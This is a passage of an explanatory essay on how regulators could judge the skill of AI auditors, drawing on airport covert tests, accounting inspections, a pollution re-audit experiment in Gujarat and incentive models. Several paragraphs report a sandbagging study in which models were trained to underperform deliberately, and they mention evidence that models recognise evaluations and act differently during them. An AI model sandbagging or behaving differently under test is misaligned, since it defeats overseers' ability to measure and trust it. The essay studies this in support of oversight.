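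Planted faults can also be harder to detect than real ones. Fishel and colleagues report that the head of the TSA told Congress in 2013 that its testers were "super terrorists" who knew the procedures exactly and could hide things better than any real attacker. They also attribute the 2015 tests to such specialists. But Roth testified that his testers were ordinary auditors with no special knowledge or training, which would make the results much harder to excuse.

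In the sandbagging game, the first team trained its models directly to underperform. A dishonest developer might do the same, but a model could also learn to underperform without its developer intending it. Taylor and colleagues think such a model might be easier to catch, because its written reasoning might reveal its plan, or harder, because it might adapt to the auditor's methods. Both of their underperforming models came from the same original model, so success at detecting them might not carry over to others.

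Someone also has to decide which faults to plant. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), a review by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, found that one TSA office chose its covert tests from a formal assessment of likely threats, while another relied largely on staff judgement. AI regulators could copy known incidents and near misses and ask several independent groups to design the other faults. The regulators and groups would still leave out any failure that nobody had imagined, as BP's engineers did at Texas City.

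### Can auditors tell that it is a test?

GAO measured how results change when a covert test isn't kept secret. TSA headquarters staff and local airport staff ran the same covert tests, and GAO compared screeners' detection rates across more than 15,000 of them over 18 months. At passenger checkpoints, screeners did better in the local tests in all three half-year periods, and the gap exceeded TSA's own limit for trustworthy results. The exact rates are classified.

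GAO's staff saw likely reasons when they watched some of the tests. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests, as he routinely did. At another, a screener said that colleagues often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. Screeners passed every local test that GAO watched, but failed many of those run from headquarters. The TSA had nonetheless been sending the local results to the White House budget office as a measure of performance. It had also known about the problem for some time. GAO's 2016 report *Aviation Security* says the TSA had concluded in 2015 that results from an earlier covert programme were unreliable and probably overstated performance.

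A secret test of an AI auditor would be harder to arrange. A regulator can't slip a faulty model or a false safety record into a developer's files unless some people at the developer help. Like the local airport staff, a developer that has chosen its own auditor and wants it to keep its licence has a strong reason to tip it off. The regulator would need to run the test itself and tell very few people about it. It would also have to make sure nobody released the faulty model or relied on the false record, just as Evans and colleagues kept their planted scans out of official records.

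Secrecy also lets a test measure the whole of audit quality, which includes reporting faults as well as detecting them. An auditor in an open test has no client to protect, so it will report everything it finds, and the test measures only its detection rate. In a secret test, the auditor believes that bad news will upset a paying customer, so it may keep quiet about what it finds.

Automated auditors may detect a test without being told about it. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that advanced models can sometimes recognise an evaluation and behave differently during one. An auditor built on such a model might search more thoroughly when the system it is auditing looks like a planted case.

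### False alarms

An auditor that declared every system dangerous would find every planted fault, so a test also needs clean systems and a score that counts how many of them the auditor wrongly flags. Buser and colleagues could not include false alarms in their airport study because the system's count of rejected bags included many that had broken some other rule, such as the limit on liquids.

In the sandbagging game, the second team's final verdicts caught one of the two underperforming models in each phase. The team also wrongly accused all three clean models in the first phase, but only two in the second. A regulator that counted only catches would have missed this improvement and concluded that the extra time and the permission to train the models had achieved nothing.

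In an invented example, a regulator gives two auditors the same 40 systems, 20 with a severe failure and 20 without. Each auditor then does 2,000 ordinary audits, in which one client in 200 has a severe failure, and performs exactly as well as in the test.

| | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty systems flagged in the test | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Clean systems flagged in the test | 10 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
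| Severe failures found in 2,000 audits | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Clean clients wrongly flagged | 995 | about 100 |
| Chance that a flagged client really has a severe failure | 0.9% | 6.6% |

Auditor A detects 90% of the faults and auditor B detects 70%. But auditor A also flags half of all clean clients, so a regulator that investigated its warnings would find a real failure about once in 112 tries, compared with about once in 15 for auditor B. Developers and officials would soon learn to ignore auditor A, and its two extra catches would then do little good.

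Auditor B is also the more skilful of the two, and finds fewer faults only because it needs to be more suspicious before it accuses a system. Psychologists separate skill from readiness to accuse by assuming that an examiner's suspicion follows one bell curve for clean cases and another for faulty ones, and that the examiner raises the alarm above some threshold. On that assumption, if auditor B lowered its threshold until it accused half of the clean systems, as auditor A does, it would find about 98% of the faulty ones. The regulator could ask auditor B to do this, but no change of threshold would make auditor A as skilful.

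How suspicious an auditor should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. With both auditors as they are, choosing A over B means about 900 more false alarms and two more severe failures caught. That is worthwhile if missing a severe failure does more than about 450 times as much harm as a false alarm. This may well be true for a model that could help cause mass deaths, provided someone still takes the alarms seriously, but it probably isn't for a fault that would cost a few companies some money.

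The clean systems need to be chosen as carefully as the faulty ones. Evans and colleagues accepted a mammogram as healthy only if the patient stayed free of cancer for at least two more years. The first team in the sandbagging game left out some combinations of model and test because its changes had made a clean model perform worse, so nobody could be sure that the model was not holding back. If a supposedly clean system has a fault that the regulator overlooked, an auditor will lose marks for finding it. A referee should therefore read the evidence behind each accusation before counting it as false.

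Twenty clean systems are also too few to measure how often an auditor raises false alarms. Auditor B wrongly flagged one of them, or 5%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.1% and 25%. Over 2,000 audits, that range would mean anywhere from three false alarms to nearly 500. Measuring a rate of 5% to within two percentage points would take about 450 clean systems, more than ten times the 42 faulty systems needed to compare two auditors on detection.

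## Inspecting and repeating the auditor's work

A regulator can also judge auditors by their ordinary work, without planting anything. Inspectors can read an auditor's files and check whether the evidence supports the conclusions, or a second auditor can examine the same client and compare results. US regulators have inspected accounting auditors' files for more than 20 years, and an experiment in India tested what happens when someone repeats an auditor's measurements.

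### Inspecting the audits of company accounts

Like severe AI failures, large accounting frauds are rare. American audit firms policed themselves until 2002, when Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) after the scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The PCAOB, a non-profit corporation, inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the US. It inspects a firm every year if the firm has more than 100 such clients, and at least once every three years otherwise.

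In *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, Aobdia explains how the PCAOB inspects audits. It picks some of a firm's finished audits, mostly ones it considers risky. A team of former auditors spends about a week on each, reading the working papers and questioning the staff who did the audit. The PCAOB records a deficiency if the firm did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion of the client's accounts, even if the accounts were correct.

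Inspecting files is attractive mainly because it can reveal differences between auditors who both report nothing. A weak auditor may have much less evidence for that report than a strong one. An inspector can see this without waiting for a disaster, even when deterrence has left little to find.

Deficiencies are also common enough to count. In 2025 the PCAOB examined parts of 780 audits at 143 firms and found deficiencies in 23% of them (Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the rates for the six largest firms:

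| Firm | Audits inspected in 2025 | Deficient, 2023 | Deficient, 2024 | Deficient, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 64 | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 64 | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 64 | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 64 | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 27 | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 29 | 86% | 60% | 34% |

One year of inspections is enough to separate the bottom two firms from the top four, whereas a comparison based on severe failures could take centuries. A year is too little to rank the top four, because the difference between three deficient audits at EY and eight at KPMG could easily be luck. Some of the gap between the two groups may come from their clients, since a company with messy records is harder to audit well.

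Inspections work best when auditors cannot predict them. Partners at large firms have told researchers that they cannot tell which of their audits the PCAOB will inspect. But the firms' internal inspections are often predictable, and Aobdia and Petacchi's *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* found that staff put more effort into the audits that end up being inspected. The extra effort makes a good rating more likely, so the rating overstates the quality of the firm's other audits.

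### Deficient audits and wrong accounts

A deficiency is a small deviation by the auditor, and a severe failure is an audit that approves seriously wrong accounts. As with AI auditors, the question is how well common deficiencies predict rare severe failures.

A company that discovers its published accounts were seriously wrong must warn investors not to rely on them and issue corrected ones. Accountants call this a "Big R" restatement. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, counted these restatements in figures published by NACD, an association of company directors. Of the 4,668 audits that the PCAOB inspected at the largest US firms between 2009 and 2022, 1,451 were deficient but only 37 led to a Big R restatement. Even if all 37 were among the deficient audits, more than 97% of deficient audits did not lead to one.

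The Center concluded that inspections had confirmed these firms' opinions 99% of the time. That goes too far, because a restatement happens only after someone notices the error. When an auditor has gathered too little evidence, nobody has confirmed that the accounts are right, and the absence of a restatement, much like the absence of incidents at an AI developer, may only mean that a problem hasn't surfaced.

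Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, also consider audit opinions extraordinarily accurate. They contrast the low rate of serious misstatements since 2007 with the 46% deficiency rate that a PCAOB chair called "unacceptably high". They estimate that investors' losses when serious restatements come to light are about 0.025% of the market's average value in a year. These figures also leave out errors nobody has noticed.

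Changing the auditor sometimes seems to help reveal errors. In PCAOB data for 2005 to 2024, just under 30% of Big R restatements followed a change of auditor in the previous year, according to the Center for Audit Quality (2025). This is only weak evidence, because new auditors may find what their predecessors missed, but troubled companies may also be more likely to change auditors.

Aobdia provides more direct evidence that deficient audits are associated with errors in the accounts. He had confidential PCAOB records of 3,997 inspected audits from 2003 to 2012, of which 27% had a deficiency. Audits of accounts that were restated in any way were about 11 percentage points more likely to have one.

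An invented example shows how much a regulator could learn from that link. Suppose 3% of audits precede a restatement, and inspectors find deficiencies in 38% of those audits and 27% of the others. Companies would then restate their accounts after about 4.2% of deficient audits and 2.6% of the rest. The regulator would be right to prefer audit firms with fewer deficiencies, but a deficiency would not show that the accounts were wrong, and most restatements would follow audits that had passed inspection.

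### When the inspector changes

A firm's score also depends on how strict its inspectors are. The combined deficiency rate of the four largest firms fell from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a critical post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, put the odds of a fall this large happening by chance at one in 14,000. If the trend since 2022 had continued, the rate would have been 17%.

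EY credits its improvement to a billion-dollar investment in technology and staff. The critic suspects that the PCAOB has become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Firms can also challenge draft findings in private before publication. Two of the four reports are dated three and nine weeks later than the others, which the critic thinks could reflect such challenges. The critic admits that any explanation is speculative because the law keeps the process secret.

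Jha's figures for other firms don't settle the matter. The deficiency rate also fell sharply at smaller American firms, from 53% to 32% among those with 100 or fewer listed clients. That counts against the idea that the PCAOB became more lenient only towards the biggest firms, but it is consistent with greater leniency towards all firms. The rate rose slightly at foreign members of the global networks, from 24% to 26%. The PCAOB's chairman says his staff are still working out what produced the results. He also plans to overhaul the inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*), which could make later years harder to compare with earlier ones.

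A regulator could check for this kind of drift by having today's inspectors grade some old files without telling them the original results. If the inspectors passed many audits that earlier inspectors had failed, the standard would have slipped. AI regulators could plan for these checks from the start, provided auditors keep their files.

### Substitutes for audit quality

Most researchers cannot see which audits failed an inspection, because the PCAOB withholds the clients' names. They instead use substitutes calculated from public records. Besides restatements, a common one is the size of a company's accruals, the part of its profit that does not correspond to cash received or paid. Managers can inflate profits through accruals, so large ones may mean that the auditor was too permissive. A profit just above zero is suspicious because managers may have adjusted the accounts to avoid reporting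 a small loss. Researchers also treat higher fees and large audit firms as signs of a better audit, since higher fees may pay for more work and large firms may have more expertise and more reputation to lose.

Two studies checked whether such measures identify bad audits. *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?* (Aobdia, 2019) compared 15 measures with the results of PCAOB inspections and audit firms' internal inspections. Three were associated with both kinds of result, seven with only one, and five with neither.

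Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng (2021), in *Measuring Audit Quality*, used accusations against auditors instead. They read 141 SEC enforcement cases and 153 investor lawsuits that judges had not dismissed, and sorted the alleged faults into 45 types. The most common were failing to gather enough evidence (200 cases), failing to take due care (177) and giving the wrong opinion (156). The other three in the top six were poor planning and supervision, lack of independence and a poor grasp of the client's internal controls. They tested whether 14 measures could predict each of the six. For comparison, they used companies whose managers had faced such cases but whose auditors had not.

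| Measure | Matched both kinds of inspection (Aobdia) | Predicted the six main accusations, with all measures tested together (Rajgopal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Restatements | Yes | All six |
| Profit just above zero | Yes | All six, but in the wrong direction |
| Audit fees | Yes | Five of six, measured as a share of everything the client paid the auditor |
| Accruals | No | One of six |

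Restatements performed best. Part of their success in the second study may come from its design, since a restatement gives lawyers an obvious reason to look for someone to sue. Using troubled companies for comparison reduces this problem but probably does not remove it. A restatement is also a failure that has already come to light, so it is closer to an incident than to a small deviation. A regulator that relied on restatements would still have to wait for rare events.

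Neither study shows that small misstatements point to serious ones. Rajgopal and colleagues could not rank the accusations by severity. The measure that comes closest to testing this is a profit just above zero, which often involves only a small adjustment. Inspectors found more deficient audits at companies with such profits, but in the other study, auditors of such companies were less likely to face the accusations in court. The studies used different companies and comparison groups, so this reversal could have several explanations. But a regulator that had validated the measure against routine inspections and then used it to look for scandals would have wrongly focused on companies whose auditors were less likely to face the accusations.

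In Aobdia's earlier study of PCAOB records, all the useful measures together explained only 6% to 15% of the variation in which audits were deficient. Audits in which the auditor warned that the client might go out of business were more likely to be deficient, although many researchers had treated such warnings as a sign of a tough auditor. Perhaps these auditors felt protected from lawsuits by the warning and so did less work.

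### Repeating audits in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India, to test what happens when someone repeats an auditor's measurements. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit by a private firm, which the factory chose and paid. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollution in the air and waste water, and sent a report to the regulator.

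Nobody trusted the audit reports. Factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories, most of them textile plants, in 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues chose about half at random for a new system with four parts:

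1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not choose another.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of payment from the factory.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within two weeks, and did not announce their visits. Auditors knew that this could happen but not where.
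4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to factories under the old system, so their readings could be compared directly with the auditors'. Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust in chimney smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors reported readings between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself for 73% of factories, while the engineers found only 19% in that range. The auditors seem to have invented readings that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

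Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. Under the new system, this fell to around 5%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at factories in the new system than at those in the old one, so the change didn't depend on replacing bad auditors with better ones.

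About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the old system account for part of the average difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

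The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions, and many remained over the limit, because the regulator mainly penalized large violations. It threatened to close a factory or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Factories had little reason to fix a small violation, even after auditors began to report it honestly.

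The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the repeated measurements, because the factories received all four changes as a package. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own. The study also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might eventually have colluded with the auditors. They tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per factory against costs of $1,300, though these figures rest on several strong assumptions.

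Re-audits also helped with deterrence. Under the new system, the pollution that auditors reported fell from season to season within each year. Repeated measurements can show whether such a decline means that the factories are cleaner or the auditors less honest. A regulator that only counted violations might have concluded that its auditors were getting lazy.

### Why re-audits worked there

Pollution has a true value that a second person can measure with the same equipment. It can change between visits, but not enough to explain why so many reports fell just below the limit. Violations were also common. About 44% of the engineers' readings at factories under the old system exceeded the limits. Repeating one reading in five therefore exposed false reports quickly.

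The auditors already knew how to measure pollution. Their main fault was failing to measure it or to report what they found. Under DeAngelo's definition of audit quality, the reform mainly raised the reporting rate. Random assignment and central payment could do the same for AI auditors, whom developers would otherwise often choose and pay. An auditor that lacks the skill to find a severe failure would need a different remedy.

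Re-audits would take a long time to expose a severe failure that an AI auditor missed. Suppose the auditor does 40 audits a year and a regulator repeats 20% of them, or eight. If one audit in 200 involves a severe failure and each auditor independently finds 60% of such failures, about one re-audit in 830 will expose a miss. At eight re-audits a year, that would happen about once every 104 years on average. The regulator could repeat more audits, or choose those of the most dangerous models, but re-audits would still mostly reveal disagreements about small deviations.

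AI systems are also harder to examine twice. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. A fair re-audit would need saved copies of the same model and the software around it, along with a record of the first auditor's tests. Without these, a regulator could not tell whether the first auditor missed a fault or the developer introduced it later.

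Finally, an engineer who measures smoke gets a number, but many AI audits end with a failed search. An auditor who spends a month trying to make a model break into a network, and fails, has learned only that the methods it tried did not work. A second auditor who fails with the same methods adds very little to what the first one learned.

### Auditors with the same blind spots

A second audit can do more than check the first, because it can help estimate how many faults nobody has found. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see how many of the next catch have marks. If one auditor finds *a* faults, another finds *b*, and *m* of these are the same, then:

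estimated total number of faults = a × b / m

Suppose two auditors examine the same group of systems and each finds 20 faults, 16 of which the other also finds. The estimated total is 20 × 20 / 16, or 25, so each auditor appears to have a detection rate of 80%. The total number of faults is the central unknown in auditing, and this method seems to let the regulator estimate it without planting any faults.

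But the formula assumes that the second auditor is as likely to find a fault the first one missed as one the first one found. Suppose the systems really contain 50 faults, 25 of which neither auditor's methods can detect. The auditors would still find 20 each, with 16 in common, and the formula would still give 25. Each auditor's true detection rate would be 40%, but the data would give no sign of the 25 undetectable faults.

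Agreement between auditors has the same weakness. In another invented example, two auditors examine the same 200 developers and decide whether each has a serious problem:

| | Auditor B clears the developer | Auditor B flags the developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Auditor A clears the developer** | 180 | 5 |
| **Auditor A flags the developer** | 5 | 10 |

The two auditors agree on 190 of 200 developers, or 95%. But only one developer has a severe failure, and it is among the 180 that both auditors cleared. Both missed the failure because neither knows how to test for it.

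If auditor A learned how to find it, agreement would fall to 94.5%. A regulator that rewarded agreement would mark auditor A down for catching the one failure that mattered. Agreement also tends to be high when most developers pass. If each auditor flagged 15 developers at random, they would still agree about 86% of the time, and two auditors who never flagged anyone would agree every time. Statisticians can correct for agreement by chance, but this doesn't reveal mistakes that both auditors make.

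Repeating the work is more useful against lapses of attention. In the mammogram study, another reading could catch a missed cancer because the radiologists all knew what a tumour looked like. A second AI auditor could likewise run a test that the first forgot, but both will leave out a test that nobody has thought of.

A regulator could reduce shared blind spots by choosing a second auditor with different training and methods. If the first auditor tested the model's behaviour, the second could examine its internal workings or compare the developer's computing bills with its records. The second auditor should not see the first one's report until it has finished its own, and a referee should investigate every disagreement instead of averaging the results. Agreement between two such auditors would be stronger evidence than agreement between two similar ones, though both could still miss the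 same failure.

PCAOB inspectors may share blind spots with the auditors they inspect. They are all former auditors, and many come from the four largest firms. This experience helps them notice thin evidence, but they check audits against the standards they used to work under. If those standards don't require a test that would expose a new kind of fraud, an auditor can have a perfect file and still miss the fraud.

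### Who would inspect AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a body like the PCAOB for AI, which they call an "auditor of auditors". This non-profit could hold auditors to account, for instance by withdrawing their accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent studies of audit quality and publish the results. A separate programme would accredit auditors at different levels and in different specialities, which makes sense because skill in one kind of audit may not carry over to another.

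They also want auditors to use reproducible procedures wherever possible, which would make re-audits easier. They propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company provides. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company, but they say nobody can yet reach the top two levels. Several of the 45 or so contributors work for organisations that test or audit AI, including METR and Apollo Research. These employers could gain from more auditing, but they might also have to submit to the new body.

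*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim et al., 2024) argues that a fixed set of audit standards would soon be out of date and could give false confidence, and it proposes a permanent board that keeps revising the methods. Such a board could reduce shared blind spots by requiring every auditor to adopt a new test once one of them had found a new kind of failure. It could also make blind spots worse if it pushed all auditors towards the same methods.

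The UK government's *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* (2025) sets out plans for a group of interested organisations to develop a code of ethics and a skills framework for auditors, as steps towards a recognised profession. Certification could keep out people with no relevant training, but a certificate would show what an auditor knows rather than how many failures they find.

A version of the PCAOB for AI could learn from two of the original's weaknesses. First, an overseer whose board and budget depend on the current government may become lenient without any change in its written standards. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, which survived only because the Senate changed the bill. Second, the PCAOB publishes a report on every inspection of a firm that audits listed companies but leaves out the clients' names, so outsiders cannot easily check whether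 deficient audits led to wrong accounts.

The new body could at least give its own researchers both sets of records. It could also keep secure copies of some audited models and re-examine them when better methods appear. An auditor would not deserve blame for missing a fault that nobody could have found at the time. But if the re-examination revealed a fault that some auditors had caught with the older methods and others had missed, the overseer would learn something about their skill that inspecting the files had not revealed.

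## Paying for findings or penalising misses: how rewards change auditors and developers

A government that cannot tell good auditors from bad ones might still be able to pay them in a way that makes good auditing more profitable. Bova and colleagues built their game-theory model to find out which payments would do this.

### How the game works

The game has five steps:

1. The government announces how it will pay auditors.
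2. Each auditor chooses to be good or poor. A good auditor buys better tools and hires better staff, which leaves it with a loss of 1 before any government payment. A poor auditor breaks even.
3. AI companies see what the auditor has chosen and decide whether to develop their systems safely. Skipping safety work is faster, so an unsafe company usually beats a safe one to the market, but it may cause a disaster.
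4. A good auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and makes it slow down to half the speed of a safe one. A poor auditor never catches anyone.
5. The government pays the auditor according to the scheme it announced.

Paying every auditor the same amount would change nothing, because a poor auditor would still end up 1 unit better off than a good one. The model compares two alternatives. Under adversarial incentives, the government pays auditors only for the unsafe companies they catch. Bova and colleagues called these "bounty incentives" in their 2023 preprint. Under vigilant incentives, the government pays every auditor but takes the money back from any it finds have missed unsafe behaviour.

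The table shows what an auditor earns for each company if the payment is 1.2.

| How companies behave | Adversarial, good auditor | Adversarial, poor auditor | Vigilant, good auditor | Vigilant, poor auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the auditor is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The top row matters most because it covers the companies whose behaviour an auditor can change. Neither auditor catches anyone there, so under adversarial incentives neither earns a bounty, and the good auditor loses the 1 it spent on quality. Under vigilant incentives, the good auditor keeps its payment of 1.2 and makes a profit of 0.2. The poor auditor fails to notice its clients cutting corners, so the government takes back its payment. Good auditing is therefore more profitable than poor auditing only under vigilant incentives.

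A bigger bounty would not fix the adversarial scheme. If companies were always unsafe, any bounty above 1.67 would cover a good auditor's costs, since the auditor would collect it 60% of the time. But once good auditors became common, companies that respond to auditing would start to behave safely, leaving auditors few bounties to collect.

The middle row shows a weakness of vigilant incentives. If companies are always safe, a poor auditor keeps the full 1.2 and a good one only 0.2. Bova and colleagues simulated 50 auditors and 50 companies that tended to copy their more successful peers. Under adversarial incentives, auditors stopped investing in quality in the long run. Under vigilant incentives, many auditors, but not all, invested in quality where it could deter unsafe behaviour. Companies sometimes drifted into being safe whoever audited them. Auditors then became complacent, and unsafe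 behaviour returned. Vigilant incentives also worked less well with only about ten AI companies, which is closer to the real market for the most advanced models.

In the bottom row, a good auditor loses money under both schemes. The vigilant figure is lower because the formula squares the detection rate, apparently to reflect that the auditor must catch two competing companies to keep its payment. Bova and colleagues regard these losses as a useful safeguard, because they lead auditors to stop investing where they cannot change what companies do. In their model, this often happens where the risk is low and society would prefer faster development anyway.

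They also tried mixing the schemes. Auditing collapsed when 20% of the money went to bounties but still worked at 10%, apparently because the vigilant part of the payment is 0.96 in the first case, which is less than the cost of quality, and 1.08 in the second. A government that spent more in total could probably afford some bounties without driving good auditors out.

### Why a count of findings is also a bounty

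A regulator can create adversarial incentives without paying anyone. Bova and colleagues warn that a reputation system would create them if it gave high ratings to auditors who report unsafe behaviour, especially if auditors needed those ratings to win well-paid work. A league table that ranked auditors by the number of small deviations they found would be such a system.

Suppose a strong auditor finds 90% of small deviations and a weak one finds 30%. The strong auditor's clients are careful because they expect to be caught, so they average two deviations each, while the weak auditor's clients average ten. If each audits 40 clients, the strong auditor reports 72 deviations and the weak one 120. Ranking auditors by the number of deviations they report would put the weak one first, and the strong one could overtake it only by letting its clients become careless.

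The detection rate would rank these two auditors correctly, but measuring it requires planting faults or repeating audits. Both cost more than counting the findings in auditors' reports, so a regulator short of money may be tempted to use the count instead.

Counting findings also gives auditors a reason to inflate them. They could report one problem as five, or treat a harmless typing error in a safety plan as a violation. Bova and colleagues expect that auditors paid for catches might exaggerate or invent unsafe behaviour, especially when companies are behaving well. They also worry about turning auditors and developers into enemies, since many people who care about AI safety work for developers.

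Many technology companies run bug bounties, which pay outside researchers for each security flaw they report. These programmes find flaws steadily for about the cost of a few extra engineers, but they are a weak counterexample because the company sets up the programme itself to get flaws fixed and is not usually penalised when someone finds one. Bova and colleagues think bug bounties would become an adversarial incentive if a regulator began to punish companies based on the results.

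Bounties could also keep giving auditors a reason to look for deviations that developers never bother to eliminate, because there would always be some to find. But developers have most reason to tolerate the deviations that nobody cares much about, so auditors could end up earning most of their bounties from the least important problems.

### The price of undiscovered misses

In the model, a poor auditor loses its payment because the government discovers every miss. In practice, many misses are never discovered, so poor auditors can keep their payment and look better than they are. The model's calculation is easy to extend to include undiscovered misses.

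Let g be the payment and q the chance that the government discovers a miss. When companies are safe only under good auditors, the expected earnings are:

good auditor: g − 1

poor auditor: g × (1 − q)

Good auditing pays better only if g, the payment as a multiple of the extra cost of good auditing, is greater than 1/q, where q is the share of misses the government discovers. If the government discovers every miss, any payment above 1 is enough. If it discovers one in ten, the payment has to exceed 10. The payment of 1.2 used in the table works only if the government discovers more than 83% of misses.

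This still assumes that every client of a poor auditor becomes unsafe. Suppose only one in 200 does, and the others are safe whoever audits them. The chance that any one audit will expose a poor auditor is then one in 2,000, so the payment must exceed 2,000, which no government would pay for each audit.

A fine on top of the lost payment would be cheaper for taxpayers. Bova and colleagues found that a high enough penalty for negligent auditors could eliminate poor auditing except where the risks are very low. They think the penalty could be much smaller than one aimed at AI companies, because auditors have less to gain from a dangerous product reaching the market. But it must still be large enough to make up for the misses that nobody discovers. If good auditing costs an extra $500,000 per audit and the chance of exposure is one in 2,000, the fine would have to be nearly $1 billion. Few auditors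 could pay that, and raising a fine beyond the amount that would bankrupt a firm gives it no more reason to audit well.

Large fines would also worry good auditors, since even they miss some failures. Bova and colleagues expect these auditors to leave the market unless they are unlikely to face a large fine, either because they rarely miss anything or because they can show that they did all they could and did not overstate their confidence.

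The better remedy is to discover more misses. Paying for accuracy was practical in Gujarat because engineers repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings and could quickly see who was wrong. Planted faults could allow a similar check for severe AI failures. Suppose a regulator secretly plants four severe faults among an auditor's 40 audits in a year, and takes back the whole year's payments if the auditor misses all four. An auditor that can find nothing would always lose the payments. One that finds 60% of severe failures has a 97% chance of keeping them, so paying about 1.03 times the cost of quality per audit would cover that cost on average.

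The scheme would be much weaker against mediocre auditors, since an auditor that finds 30% of severe failures would still keep its payments 76% of the time. It also only works if auditors can't recognise the planted faults. If they could, they would need to work hard on only four audits a year.

### Liability and insurance

Governments could instead leave the judging of auditors to insurers, who would lose money by getting it wrong. LawAI propose compulsory liability insurance for AI developers, as an alternative to letting developers choose and pay their own verification organisations. If a developer harmed other people, its insurer would have to compensate them, so the insurer would have a financial reason to assess the developer's safety accurately and to demand auditors who find real dangers.

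The insurer has this reason before anything goes wrong. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing $10 billion of insured damage, and a good auditor would reduce this to 1%. By insisting on the good auditor, the insurer would save $100 million a year on average, even though in most years it would have no claim to pay either way.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists ways insurers can influence their clients. They can charge riskier clients more, make each client pay part of any loss, monitor what clients do, or refuse to cover those that don't follow certain safety practices. They can also investigate claims and refuse to pay if a client broke the terms. These efforts have to outweigh moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the damage.

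Insurance has improved safety in other industries. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* gives the example of the Philadelphia Contributionship, a fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752. It encouraged people to build with brick and spread methods of preventing fires. House fires were common enough for an insurer to learn within a few years which buildings burned, but an insurer of AI disasters would have far less data.

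Suppose an insurer covers five developers, each with a one in 200 chance of a disaster in any year. The insurer has a 78% chance of going ten years without a claim. If the true risk were four times as high, that chance would still be 36%. An insurer that had badly underestimated the danger, perhaps because it trusted a poor auditor, could easily collect premiums for a decade without finding out. Meanwhile, it could take customers from more cautious rivals by charging less. Trout notes that critics of insurance as regulation have documented insurers underpricing risk to gain market share and encouraging clients to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information.

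Insurers also don't know which AI models their clients run, what they use them for, or whether their stated safety controls exist. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this the most fundamental failure in the market. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and CSIS says that even then insurers had no reliable way to verify their clients' security, so they could price the risk without doing much to reduce it.

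Some insurers would rather avoid the risk altogether. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, citing the Financial Times, reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for government permission to limit their cover for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Another insurer, Mosaic, called the technology too much of a "black box". These mistakes mostly cause ordinary business losses, which should be easier to insure than a catastrophe.

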